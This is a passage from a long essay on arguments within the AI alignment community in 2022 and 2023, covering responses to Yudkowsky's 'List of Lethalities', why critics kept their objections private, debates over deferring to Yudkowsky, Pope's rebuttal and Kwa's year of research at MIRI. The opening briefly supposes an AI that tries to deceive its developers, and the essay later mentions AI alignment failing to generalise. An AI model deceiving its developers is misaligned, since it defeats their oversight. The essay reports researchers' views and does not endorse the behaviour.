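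The disagreements outnumbered the agreements. Christiano accepted that people must succeed on the first critical try, but thought Yudkowsky understated how much they could learn from earlier tries that would not kill anyone. For example, an AI might try to deceive its developers before it was any good at it, and they could then study the problem. He doubted that one decisive act by an aligned AI was the only way to prevent dangerous ones. He also thought Yudkowsky slid from "this is hard" to "nobody can do this in time", and was more confident of a sudden takeoff than his arguments justified. In Christiano's view, a pessimist has to show that none of the research people might do over the coming decades would work, not just find holes in today's proposals.

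He also said that nobody else had written the list because other researchers did not consider such a document especially helpful and had been busy with other things.

Christiano was not gentle, but he told readers which parts of the pessimists' case he accepted before he attacked the rest. People who shared only some of his objections could then say so without taking a side. The first person to do so explained why he had not spoken earlier.

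### "Why privately?!"

A commenter, apparently Sam Marks, a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment, wrote below Christiano's reply that he had privately listed his own disagreements when Yudkowsky's post appeared, and was happy to find how much the two lists overlapped. He went through the shared points and then added a few of his own. In one, he disagreed with both Christiano and Yudkowsky, saying that companies might have to solve some alignment problems early for commercial reasons, since nobody can sell a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things. He also said it "seems insane" to expect progress only from people who had noticed the danger unaided, when nobody demands that climate researchers discover climate change for themselves.

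Yudkowsky replied, "Why privately?!" He asked whether people worried about how others would receive their disagreement until Christiano disagreed first. He thought the same thing had happened on his own side, where the tone of AI risk discussion had changed once he said openly that everybody was dead. He wrote that if optimists were also waiting for permission, they needed to start talking, especially if they thought they had solutions.

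The student decided to treat the question as a real one. He said he would try to give his true reasons, not those he endorsed or those that made him look good, and he ranked them from most to least important:

1. Turning a private list into a proper post would have taken a lot of effort, and he had decided that it was not worth it.
2. He had no name in the field and feared that readers would take his opinions for "the ramblings of a self-impressed newcomer". He was especially careful of his reputation because he was changing careers.
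3. He expected someone more established to publish a better rebuttal, and someone did.
4. He felt a general anxiety about posting, in case his ideas were dumb or nobody took them seriously.
5. He thought the list was somewhere between unhelpful and harmful and was "pretty mad about it". He worried that a reply would sound angrier than he would want on reflection, which would also hurt his reputation.
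6. He was going to teach a Harvard course on the kind of decision theory that MIRI studies, and had thought of inviting Yudkowsky to give a guest lecture. He doubted that Yudkowsky would come if he knew him as the author of an angry list. This was perhaps 1% of his hesitation, and he included it because it was funny.

He added that on the morning after the list appeared, a friend asked how he was, and he said he wished he had a mood ring with a colour for being mad at Eliezer Yudkowsky.

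The critic publicly gave Yudkowsky a ranked list of his reasons for staying silent, and better evidence on this question would be hard to find. The comment shows that at least one capable person wrote detailed objections and withheld them, partly because he feared for his reputation. It gives much less support to the stronger claim that Yudkowsky's tone silenced him. His top reason was the effort involved, and his third was a sensible guess that someone else would write the criticism, which would have applied just as well to a courteous list.

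He did not attribute his fear for his reputation to Yudkowsky's remarks about other researchers either. He said that LessWrong had a fair number of posts by people with a shallow understanding of alignment, and that famous debates attract more of them, so he did not begrudge readers who first assumed that his was another. He was afraid of his own tone rather than Yudkowsky's. Tone is most clearly relevant to his anger, but even there he said he was angry because he thought the list was unhelpful, and he did not mention the insults.

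The reasons are not fully separate, though. People decide whether a post is worth the effort partly by guessing how readers will receive it. An unknown author who expects to be scorned or ignored may decide that a post isn't worth several days of careful writing, and sincerely give effort as the reason. A friendlier forum could therefore have weakened this critic's first reason by weakening his second. His ranking doesn't show by how much, and he was only one person describing his own motives after the fact.

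### Whether a founder can say "just talk"

Another commenter told Yudkowsky that he had a blind spot about how his position as a community leader worked. The commenter said that when a very well-respected member writes a long, angry post showing that nobody else can do original work, and says he is tired of having to criticise all their plans, people stop proposing plans because they don't want to add to the noise or look stupid. The commenter thought most readers would conclude that they "should just shut up", even if they thought they had a solution, though prominent people like Christiano might be an exception.

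Yudkowsky objected to this account because a person who believed they could not think about alignment would be unlikely to write a bulleted list of his mistakes. Someone who writes such a list and then hides it, he said, is probably "anticipating social pushback that isn't just from me". This was a good point about the student, who clearly had not deferred to anyone. He had read "A List of Lethalities", rejected much of it and worried about what readers in general would think of him.

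"Respectfully, no shit Sherlock," one person replied to Yudkowsky, adding that this is what happens when a community leader makes it normal to condescend to people who ask questions. The writer described themselves as a layperson whose mental health had suffered from thinking about Yudkowsky's arguments. They said they would never post their questions on LessWrong because they expected to be mocked, either by Yudkowsky or by someone who had learned from his example. They said the site had become noticeably more hostile since the April post, and held him at least partly responsible. They did not want him to hide his anger or pretend that things were better than they were.

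On this account, Yudkowsky is also partly responsible for pushback from other people. That may be true, but the comment contains no example of someone copying him, and a crowd can be unkind to beginners without imitating anyone. A calmer participant agreed that the pushback did not come only from Yudkowsky and that he could not eliminate it, but thought he could make people a lot less afraid.

Someone then told the layperson that they were right but were doing what they accused Yudkowsky of, and should set a better example. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that condescension from high-prestige people does not promote the same norms as impertinence from low-prestige people. A newcomer who is rude to a founder mostly damages their own reputation, while a founder's rudeness can show everyone else how they may treat newcomers. In November, commenters had applied the opposite standard to Shimi,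 examining his tone more strictly than Yudkowsky's.

One participant claimed that the quality an argument needed to get a hearing was "much higher for people who disagree with Eliezer." They said everyone would gang up on critics who fell short to explain how wrong they were, so people filtered their disagreements with him more carefully. The participant thought this also protected other famous users, including the one they were replying to.

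Nobody in the thread tested this. A test would have to compare how readers received equally good comments for and against Yudkowsky, and any such sample would omit the comments people decided not to post. Barnett's comment, which received 145 points, and the replies by Hubinger and Christiano show that strong dissenting comments could do well, but they may still have been held to a higher standard.

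### Judging the claims and ignoring the man

The famous user had started that exchange with advice. They agreed that Yudkowsky's posts had a silencing effect, and called it unfortunate, but they did not want it to govern their own thinking. When they noticed themselves calculating status while reading him, they told themselves to stop. They treated Yudkowsky as a source of claims, many interesting and some true, and evaluated "Everyone's ideas are awful" like any other claim. It did not matter to them whether he thought them a fool, because they wanted to solve the problem and winning his respect would not do that.

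The participant who complained of a higher standard called this a failure to model the world, because people care about status and anyone who wants to win has to take that into account. The famous user then clarified that the method helped them think for themselves but did not fix the forum. They agreed that the incentives around disagreeing with Yudkowsky were bad, and blamed this partly on his "condescension and rudeness" and partly on other failures, such as readers who assume from the start that he must be right. They also said they welcomed disagreement with themselves.

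This is excellent advice about thinking, and the student had in effect followed it. He had ignored who Yudkowsky was, judged the claims and found many of them weak. But he had held back because of the consequences of publishing, and an unknown person looking for work in a small field can't reduce those by deciding not to care. The famous user could safely be indifferent to Yudkowsky's opinion, as Shah had been during the recorded debates.

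Another reader was drawn to Yudkowsky by the manner that intimidated others. This reader had a plan for reducing AI risk and said they would go to Yudkowsky first if he offered to evaluate such plans. They found it easier to see what he cared about because he was so obviously not trying to look professional or impressive. They trusted him to recognise a good idea even if it came from a nobody, and were less sure that people who were also protecting an image would do so.

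That is a reasonable argument about sincerity. Someone who gets a polite reply has to guess how much of it is politeness, and does not have that problem with Yudkowsky. But a blunt critic can be sincere and mistaken, and the reader was imagining a private assessment they had asked for. The student was deciding whether to contradict Yudkowsky in public, which takes a different kind of trust.

### How silence can keep itself going

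Yudkowsky had asked whether people were waiting for Christiano to disagree first. Granovetter (1978) modeled this kind of waiting in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. He gave each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person begins to gain more than they lose by joining in. People with more to lose have higher thresholds, so he expected teachers without tenure to wait longer than tenured colleagues before joining a strike. A student trying to enter a field is in much the same position as a teacher without tenure.

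Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which sets off the person with threshold 1, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the riot ends after one broken window. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would report a mob of radicals in the first case and one troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

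The same reasoning applies to objections. As an invented example, suppose ten critics have each written a private rebuttal, and each will publish once a certain number of the others have.

| Thresholds of the ten critics | What happens first | How many publish in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Nobody goes first | 0 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | A well-known critic with threshold 1 publishes anyway | 10 |
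| 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | The critic with threshold 1 publishes anyway | 1 |
| 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | The same critic publishes, and the others count that as two people | 10 |

In the first row, all ten people disagree with the famous author, but nobody says so because each is waiting for at least one other person to publish first. In the second, a well-known critic publishes without waiting. The other person with threshold 1 follows, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually everyone else. In the third row, only one threshold changes, from 1 to 2, and nobody follows the critic. In the fourth, the thresholds stay the same, but the critic is famous enough to count as two people. Both people with threshold 2 now publish, which brings the apparent total to four. The people with thresholds 3 and 4 then publish, and the rest follow. Granovetter allowed for this kind of extra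 weight by letting a friend's behaviour count for more than a stranger's.

The economist Timur Kuran explained how such a group can mislead itself. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he asked why revolutions that look inevitable afterwards take nearly everyone by surprise. In the spring of 1978, Khomeini told his close associates that the Shah would survive, less than a year before the Shah fled Iran. In Kuran's model, a person's benefit from taking a public position is V = R(y) + N(y | x), where x is the position they privately hold and y is the one they state in public. R is the reputation they gain from stating y, which grows with the number of other people who support the same side. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which shrinks as y moves away from x. While the opposition looks small, R can outweigh N even for people who privately detest the government, and their public support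 for it makes the opposition look smaller still.

Kuran called this preference falsification, although the student had never claimed to agree with Yudkowsky. In Kuran's simplified model, everyone publicly supports one side or the other. A LessWrong reader can instead say nothing and keep a clear conscience, so hiding an objection hardly lowers N. Silence still misleads other people. The student could not tell how many others had written similar lists, and Yudkowsky, who saw none of them, thought he was nearly alone in being able to do this work.

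In these models, widespread private disagreement can coexist with public silence for a long time. That doesn't show it happened on LessWrong in June 2022, since nobody measured anyone's threshold and only one person in the thread described a private list. The site would have looked the same if the other readers had agreed with Yudkowsky or been busy. Granovetter warned against inferring what individuals want from what a group does, which is a reason not to read the silence as either agreement or suppressed dissent.

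The student's third reason does not fit the models well. In both models, each person who speaks makes it easier for the next, but the student had also been waiting for someone senior to make his own post unnecessary. He said he would not be surprised if other people were now wondering whether to publish the rebuttals they had been drafting. A famous critic who goes first may therefore leave some people with no reason to publish, even if others become less afraid to. After Christiano's post, the student posted a comment comparing the two lists, which took far less work than the post he had decided against.

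Another way to end the silence is to lower everyone's threshold for speaking up, and several people in the thread suggested how. One proposed a place for dumb solutions that will never work, like LessWrong's threads for dumb questions. Someone objected that people who label their own honest thinking as dumb are not taking it seriously. The reply was that people who already believe their ideas are worthless will only post them in a place meant for worthless ideas, so the site might as well provide one and mark it clearly. Another participant summarised a book on preventing disasters, which says that encouraging subordinates to criticise is often not enough, and that leaders do better to admit their own mistakes and schedule regular conversations so that nobody has to take the initiative in raising a problem.

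Yudkowsky had only said that people should talk, but his question got at least one more answer. Someone wrote that reading his list had made them more hopeful about alignment, because they had expected a new obstacle and had not found one. They then gave their own objection, starting with the point that humans are the only general intelligences anyone has observed.

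## June 2022: the argument over how far to defer to Yudkowsky

The student had read Yudkowsky's list, disagreed with much of it and kept quiet. Ben Garfinkel of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, worried instead about readers who had simply come to agree. He published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, around the time of Christiano's reply.

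### Garfinkel's case

Garfinkel argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate of AI risk no more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. He took the risk seriously, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage. He thought Yudkowsky's arguments were well worth reading, and noted that Yudkowsky did not ask for deference and had often warned against it. But he had heard worrying stories about newcomers, who might not know how widely opinions in the field varied. He also feared "deference cascades", in which people adopt the views of others who are themselves deferring.

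Garfinkel's evidence was a set of Yudkowsky's past predictions. Until at least 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team might build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that would improve its own code and become overwhelmingly powerful without needing much computing power. Garfinkel thought these predictions showed that Yudkowsky tended to state dramatic views too confidently.

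A long reply, apparently by Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, compared the nanotechnology example to digging up someone's old high-school essay. Habryka pointed out that Yudkowsky had called his date for AI only a guess and had long ago disowned his opinions from that period. Habryka also thought Yudkowsky had been roughly right in the debate with Hanson. Garfinkel answered that few 20-year-olds decide that a technology will soon kill everyone and then start an organisation to deal with it. The nanotechnology prediction also closely resembled the one Yudkowsky was now making about AI.

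### Did readers believe the post because of its author?

Garfinkel decided to write after seeing the reaction to "Death with Dignity". The post contained no significant new arguments, yet it had alarmed many people, and he could not imagine a similar post by anyone else having nearly as large an effect. He inferred that Yudkowsky's beliefs, and not only his arguments, were influencing the community.

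A commenter who worked at MIRI, apparently Bensinger, disagreed, saying that the recorded debates had already set out Yudkowsky's reasons and that most of the post was about how to think clearly in a desperate situation. Someone else asked how many of the people who now shared Yudkowsky's views had read those debates. This person also thought deference could be a problem even if people weren't relying on "deference alone". People might read the arguments on both sides and then adopt Yudkowsky's judgment of which were better, because of his position, his confidence, his emotive style or his references to complicated models he did not explain. That seems more realistic than readers ignoring the arguments altogether, and it would be harder for readers to notice in themselves.

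Another commenter suggested that Yudkowsky's arguments might be good, and new to many readers even if he had made them before. Someone replied that a "List of Lethalities" by an unknown blogger would probably have gone unread. They had read Yudkowsky's carefully, mostly because of his track record and writing ability, and had then thought about it. Yudkowsky's fame won him this reader's attention rather than their agreement, but it could still distort a debate, because an equally good objection by an unknown author might go unread.

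Other explanations don't require much deference to Yudkowsky personally. A vivid description of everyone dying can upset people no matter who writes it. The title also presented the post as news about MIRI. A reader who became gloomier because MIRI's leaders were pessimistic was deferring to a group of researchers, and might have reacted the same way to an announcement by Soares.

Separating these effects would have required showing the post to readers with and without Yudkowsky's name and asking for their P(doom) before and after. Nobody did this, and regular readers would probably have recognised his style anyway. The size of the reaction is therefore good evidence that his name attracted readers, but only weak evidence about why people believed him. Better evidence for Garfinkel's view is that some readers had said outright in April that they accepted the forecast because it was Yudkowsky's.

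### Ngo on bold claims and cautious people

Ngo agreed that many people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight, and that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident. He nevertheless downvoted the post and called its central claim "transparently false". He considered Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic, and thought that anyone who breaks new ground will get things wrong.

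Ngo thought deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas deserve attention, since there are far too many to examine them all. For that purpose, originality matters more than calibration (attaching the right probabilities to one's claims). Someone who is 90% sure of an important idea that deserves 45% has made a serious forecasting error, but has still drawn other people's attention to an idea worth examining.

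He also thought that Garfinkel's method rewarded people for saying little. A critic could list ten failures by a researcher who got half of twenty bold predictions right, but none by a colleague who made no predictions, even though nobody learns anything from a lack of predictions. The method would also favour people who adjust their public estimates towards everyone else's over people who report what their own reasoning implies. Ngo feared a cycle in which people defer to people who are deferring, while anyone who thinks originally in public loses influence because of a few badly chosen examples. If he was right, such criticism would make people less willing to disagree with the consensus.

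Garfinkel replied that being unusually innovative is different from having unusually reliable estimates. The first person to take a neglected theory seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, and may have been early only because they were too confident. He also thought the community had already accepted that AI risk deserved attention, and now needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was closer to 5% or 99%.

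Shah thought Ngo's view suited researchers better than people who had to make decisions. He gave the example of a funder choosing between work on AI and work on engineered pandemics. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing extinction from a pandemic matters in only one future in 10,000. If the figure is 50%, it matters in half of them, so the same work is 5,000 times as valuable. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure only second-hand, and Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was around 95%, which would still leave a tenfold difference.

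Ngo answered that people should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence, rather than adopt his literal numbers, and then let his worldview influence some of their decisions. He imagined an organisation whose value depended on a few of Yudkowsky's key claims, which Yudkowsky thought 90% likely and Ngo 10%. A funder could halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45%, give it 30% of the weight, and give the other 70% to researchers who agreed with Ngo. The result is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205, only about twice the 0.10 the funder would get by ignoring Yudkowsky.

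Shah called this "a crazy way to do cost-effectiveness analyses", because it seemed to imply that no project could ever be vastly better than another. Ngo explained that he wanted people to divide their resources among worldviews, not average their probabilities. Shah accepted this as a reasonable model, though he still thought the share each worldview received mattered a great deal. The word "crazy" did not visibly harm the conversation. Shah and Ngo were both established researchers who knew each other's work, and Shah gave reasons for his criticism.

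### Why a review of someone's record reads as a demotion

Ngo said he had phrased his reply strongly because arguments about deference are "intrinsically closely linked to status interactions". A person's status in the community is largely how seriously others take what they say. A writer who tells readers to defer to someone less is therefore also asking them to lower that person's status, whether or not the writer intends it. Ngo thought Garfinkel had not been nearly careful enough to keep his post from becoming a simple instruction to trust Yudkowsky less.

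Ngo later described a version of Garfinkel's post that he would have found more useful and less controversial. In that version, Garfinkel would have said that people were overreacting to "Death with Dignity", explained where he thought Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, and shown why readers weren't allowing for it, so that they could correct for particular errors. Ngo also recommended Christiano's list of agreements and disagreements, which Garfinkel agreed was more useful than his own post.

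Garfinkel had tried to keep the argument calm by calling the examples "cherry-picked" in a heading and deliberately choosing a bland title. The title partly backfired, because Habryka thought it made a list of failures look like a balanced assessment. Habryka also wrote that he was unlikely to engage with replies in much depth, partly because he expected the framing to make the discussion "unnecessarily conflicty", though he did later answer several people. Expecting needless conflict was the kind of reason Yudkowsky's critics usually gave for staying out of an argument, but Habryka was on Yudkowsky's side.

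One participant was slightly surprised that the forum's rules allowed the post, and wanted people to be able to make a confident mistake without having it count against everything they said later. Another replied that prohibiting such posts would harm the community more than allowing them. The commenter from MIRI worried that singling out Yudkowsky, whom they saw as unusually weird and candid, might discourage others from sharing unusual views. But this commenter also guessed that people deferred to him far too much, because they deferred too much to everyone. The commenter preferred even a "crappy discussion" of his record to none.

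That last preference seems right. Newcomers to a field have to rely on somebody, and if nobody may discuss a founder's mistakes, they will rely on reputation alone. Ngo's objection is a good reason for such reviews to explain each error in a way readers can check, but not a reason to avoid writing them.

The thread also contains some direct evidence about willingness to criticise Yudkowsky. A relative newcomer had been puzzled by how little pushback there was against confident predictions of doom within ten years, and had put it down to "reverence and fealty". Another commenter hinted that people felt unable to discuss certain problems. Someone replied that they knew of no such secret, but admitted that anyone who wanted to work in effective altruism had "self-interested incentives to not be too critical of Eliezer". They did not mention how Yudkowsky treats critics. Readers still supported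 Garfinkel, whose post had 234 karma from 156 votes by one commenter's count, although voting is much less risky for a job-seeker than signing a criticism.

### What Garfinkel took back

Garfinkel later wrote a long comment on what he had got right and wrong in his post. He admitted that he had hardly tried to support his main claim, that Yudkowsky's bad predictions at least cancelled out the reasons to give his estimates extra weight. Those reasons were that Yudkowsky had thought about AI risk for longer than almost anyone and had developed many of the original arguments. Garfinkel said he should have either defended the claim or presented the post only as some evidence about how reliable Yudkowsky's estimates were.

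He also regretted not explaining how he had found the examples. A few years earlier, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and had formed the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He picked the examples that came to mind, then realised he could not defend them as representative. He did not want to take the time for a thorough search, so he called them cherry-picked. He would also have softened or removed an example about one of Yudkowsky's technical arguments, because Shah and Habryka had since shown him a more favourable reading of the argument.

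Garfinkel stood by the rest. He still thought that Yudkowsky's record suggested a bias towards dramatic predictions, that deference to Yudkowsky shaped many people's views, and that the community should publicly discuss the records of its influential thinkers. Habryka and Ngo thanked him for the update, but Habryka objected to the phrase "at each stage", since the two clearest examples came from the very beginning of Yudkowsky's career. Like Shimi in November, Garfinkel had publicly listed his own mistakes, but he conceded much less, and his comment was mostly about his evidence, not his manners.

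### Who stays to disagree

One commenter said that people who doubted Yudkowsky should remember that Soares was just as capable, had entered the field much later and had reached nearly the same conclusions. Someone replied that this was not much independent evidence, because Soares was the director of MIRI and nobody was likely to get that job without agreeing with Yudkowsky. Garfinkel had raised the same problem about the whole field in a footnote, warning that the people who spend years on AI risk may be those who were most inclined to believe in it.

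Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, developed this worry in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (January 2023). He put the chance of catastrophe at around 10% and thought something was going wrong when people treated it as almost certain. He argued that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments for AI risk, while no group had put the same effort into arguments against it. People who find the idea absurd when they first hear it go and do something else instead of staying to refute it.

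An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 100 people hear the case for AI risk, and half of them put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and half at 50%. The average is 25.5%. If nine in ten of the doubters lose interest, but only one in ten of the worried do, 5 doubters and 45 worried people remain. Their average is about 45%, though nobody has changed their mind, deferred to anyone or kept quiet out of fear. A newcomer would meet nine worried people for every doubter and might take that as a sign of where the arguments lead.

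Sempere thought that social pressure added to this. He had noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the community lives, often came to think AI more dangerous. He suspected that influential people there treated high estimates as the rational ones, which gave newcomers a strong incentive to be persuaded. He felt some of this pressure himself, since his own circle expected him to accept an argument by Soares against a method that tends to produce lower estimates. He had also taken part in a rationality camp for young people, and came away thinking that separating people from their normal lives makes them receptive to strange ideas, true or false. (An instructor told him that the camp had since split from the organisation that used to run it and was trying to reduce such effects.)

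Sempere acknowledged the weaknesses of this evidence. He was relying partly on a gut feeling, and largely reacting to a worldview he had met between 2016 and 2019 that perhaps nobody still held. People who move to the Bay Area may also change their minds because they hear better arguments there, or may move because they are already becoming worried. One commenter accepted that some social pressure existed but thought people faced more pressure in the opposite direction everywhere else. AI risk sounds like science fiction, and the commenter had needed time and like-minded company to weigh it properly. The commenter added that if Sempere had felt pushed to agree, he was probably right about his own experience.

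Someone at 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, also replied, in a personal capacity. They found the arguments of people with high estimates persuasive, but worries like Sempere's led them to lower their own estimate to near 5%. They called this deferring "at a discount", and noticed that it could reward exaggeration, because researchers who expect listeners to discount their estimates have a reason to state higher ones. Someone else thought that this incentive might exist but did not see it having an effect.

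## 2023: unanswered objections and complaints about harsh conversations

In 2023 the alignment researcher Quintin Pope published a long reply to an interview in which Yudkowsky had told the podcast Bankless that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope put the chance at about 5%. He had noticed that optimists usually attacked the pessimists' conclusion in general terms and ignored their specific arguments, so he went through the interview claim by claim. This was the kind of engagement that pessimists had often complained critics would not offer. Many of the comments on his post were about how much of an answer a critic like him deserves.

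### Pope's objections and Yudkowsky's short replies

One of Pope's main objections was to Yudkowsky's argument that training will fail to give an AI the intended goal, just as evolution failed with humans. Pope answered that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness (success in leaving descendants), so evolution could not select for caring about it. It also could not select against wanting ice cream, which did not exist. AI developers can show a system a great deal about human values during training and correct unwanted behaviour when they see it. This difference is real, but an AI can know what people value without sharing those values, so the objection weakens Yudkowsky's analogy without showing that training will work.

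Pope also objected that AI systems improving themselves while running was less of a leap than Yudkowsky suggested. ChatGPT could already learn from its conversations with users if its developers set it up that way, but they had not found it practical.

Yudkowsky's first comment began, "This is kinda long." He asked Pope for the strongest part, in case he had time to check just one, and wondered why Pope had answered an off-the-cuff podcast instead of more detailed arguments. Pope offered the section on self-improvement, where he was "pretty sure you're just wrong", but said he would most like a response on evolution. Yudkowsky responded on self-improvement. He said Pope had "straightforwardly completely misunderstood" his remark, which meant only that GPT-4 does not get smarter each time somebody runs it. Pope admitted that this reading had never occurred to him, because he would not have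 compared a person's lifetime of learning with a single run of a finished model. He thanked Yudkowsky, added the correction to his post, and explained why he thought the corrected argument was still wrong.

The blunt two-line reply cleared up a misunderstanding, and Pope did not seem to mind the bluntness. But Pope's post covered more than a dozen of Yudkowsky's claims, and Yudkowsky addressed only one of them in that exchange. He did not answer the argument about evolution, which was the one Pope most wanted him to address.

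In another comment, Yudkowsky said that anyone who wanted to engage with his ideas should pick an item from "A List of Lethalities". Pope had done so seven months earlier, in a post that quoted the list's item on evolution and explained why he gave the analogy little weight. He said the post had since attracted less than 5% as many comments as his reply to the podcast got in a day. Someone who seemed to be a site moderator explained that people enjoy discussing the flaws in off-the-cuff remarks. If so, Pope's careful response to Yudkowsky's strongest written case drew little notice, and he got Yudkowsky's attention only when he criticised a weaker version.

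### Whether Yudkowsky owed a longer answer

One commenter was angry that somebody had done the work of engaging with Yudkowsky's ideas and been told that the result was long, and asked why others should bother if Yudkowsky was going to brush them off. A reader who had mostly agreed with Yudkowsky for years and had given money to MIRI called the response "insanely disappointing". Others pointed out that Yudkowsky was famous for very long posts.

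His defenders replied that he had already debated critics extensively. They thought that nobody has a duty to answer everyone, and that offering to answer one point was better than saying nothing. One argued that he could expect to learn little from another critic of the same broad view, since long discussions with Christiano, Ngo and Shah had not changed his mind. This is a sensible way to ration time, but it assumes that the new critic has nothing new to offer. Pope thought he did have something new. He had his own theory of how people acquire their values, and much had happened in machine learning since 2021.

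Another critic thought that Yudkowsky was ignoring new evidence, such as the finding that researchers could build human preferences into a language model during its initial training on text, instead of correcting it afterwards, and that the results improved with more data. The critic concluded that developers could align an AI to any goal they chose. Someone who questioned this at length called it an extremely strong statement and doubted that results about what present language models say would carry over to far more powerful systems that act in the world. The critic conceded that some of the reasoning was inference. Yudkowsky may well have shared the questioner's doubt, but the critic could not know that, and went on to tell readers to ignore Yudkowsky's arguments altogether because he would never become more optimistic.

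Both sides could be right about how often Yudkowsky replied. Suppose that 40 people a year write a serious objection to a well-known author, and that each careful reply takes six hours. Answering them all once would take 240 hours, or six full working weeks, and some critics would then write back. If the author answers four, he can truthfully say that he debates strong critics, even though the other 36 are right that he ignored them. An argument that seems fresh to the critic, and gets one dismissive line in return, may be one the author is reading for the twentieth time. Weariness is also a plausible explanation for Yudkowsky's short replies, since he had described himself as tired and unwell in June 2022, but in Pope's thread he mentioned only a lack of time.

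This also makes silence hard to interpret. The disappointed donor slightly lowered their estimate of the chance of doom because of Yudkowsky's response, presumably reasoning that he would have answered if he could. That inference works only if he answers weak objections more often than strong ones. If the author in the example replied to 20% of weak objections and 10% of strong ones, he would leave 80% of the weak ones and 90% of the strong ones unanswered, so his silence would be only about 0.17 bits of evidence that an objection was strong. If he preferred to answer strong objections, his silence would be slight evidence that an objection was weak.

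One commenter suggested making better use of Yudkowsky's time by letting people bet, on a prediction market, on whether he would find a given post worth the effort. He could then read the posts that did well. Another thought his answer would be valuable to the community even if he learned nothing from writing it. The most useful suggestion came from someone who thought Pope was trying to change the beliefs of the large audience that had heard Yudkowsky's arguments on the podcast, and was not really asking for Yudkowsky's attention. On this view, any pessimist who knew the arguments could have replied. But readers who believe an argument partly because Yudkowsky makes it may not accept a reply from someone else, and Pope had asked for Yudkowsky's own view on evolution.

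### A year of research under Soares

Soares had a similar problem in private, with a few people who wanted much more of his time. *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (2023), by Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, is a written dialogue in which Kwa and several teammates looked back on a MIRI project that ran from September 2022 to September 2023. Vivek Hebbar, whom Kwa had joined MIRI to work with, had asked Soares to mentor him and some friends. As Soares remembered it, he was happy to provide money but reluctant to give them much personal attention. They settled for occasional attention and gave the arrangement what he called a "sad/grudging shot".

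The team talked to Soares for about four hours a day in one week out of every six. Kwa thought that with short weekly meetings they would have found out much sooner when they were going wrong, but Soares said this would be harder on him. They began by studying the "sharp left turn", Soares's idea that an AI's abilities may extend to new situations further than its alignment does. Later they tried to understand how an idealised goal-directed mind works. No one on the team had much research experience, and they usually dropped a line of work after a few days or months because it was intractable or turned out not to be what they wanted. Kwa was underwhelmed by the results, and blamed the team's inexperience and Soares's unusual methods as well as the difficulty of talking to him.

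Kwa said Soares and Yudkowsky would state a very surprising view about alignment in the tone of someone remarking that grass is green, and then not really explain it. When Soares thought somebody had misunderstood or taken a wrong approach, he became visibly distressed and sad. "I think this conditioned us to express less disagreement with him," Kwa wrote. Kwa still had many disagreements with Soares's picture of the world, but was "too afraid to bring them all up", and expected Soares to stop talking to him out of despair if he did.

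Kwa spent a year with Soares, and his account is unusually direct testimony that a leading pessimist's manner suppressed objections. But he was describing private meetings, and he was discouraged by Soares's sadness. He did not mention insults or fear for his career. He wrote that he felt little resentment, because he thought Soares was acting rationally given his beliefs. He was also willing to publish all this under his own name, along with Soares's reply.

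The team's work stayed out of public debate more because of secrecy than sadness. Soares thought his ideas might help people build more powerful AI, so the team got his approval before passing on anything he told them. They were free to share their own ideas, but most of those grew out of his, and they would have had to work out which parts came from whom before publishing. Kwa said this strongly discouraged them from sharing at all. When they finally talked to an outside researcher, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner.

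Kwa's teammates had different experiences. In the dialogue that Bird Concept and colleagues published, Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, said that he had learned more in those months than in any other part of his life. He agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment, and guessed that communication problems had about doubled the time it took, but thought that Soares had done a good job given his goals. Hebbar was still pursuing a direction that he said would not have existed without Soares's mentoring. Peter Barnett's view was between Gillen's and Kwa's. The team had often lost months on work that Soares did not think promising, and Barnett found the conversations uncomfortable, but he also felt "much less of an idiot" about alignment than a year before.

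Soares said that he had skimmed only a little of the dialogue, and that it left out how reluctantly he had taken on the role. He also disputed a complaint that he had let Kwa spend months on two side projects without saying that he saw little value in them. He recalled saying that he did not see how they would help, but that Kwa should go ahead if he felt he had something to learn. Kwa had mistaken this permission for approval and lost months to the misunderstanding, although neither man had been rude.

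### Two harsher accounts

Readers were more interested in Soares's manner than in Kwa's research. Kwa found this distracting, and on 7 October 2023 a moderator moved the comments from *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* to a separate page, *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience*. The two most serious complaints on that page came from people outside Kwa's team.

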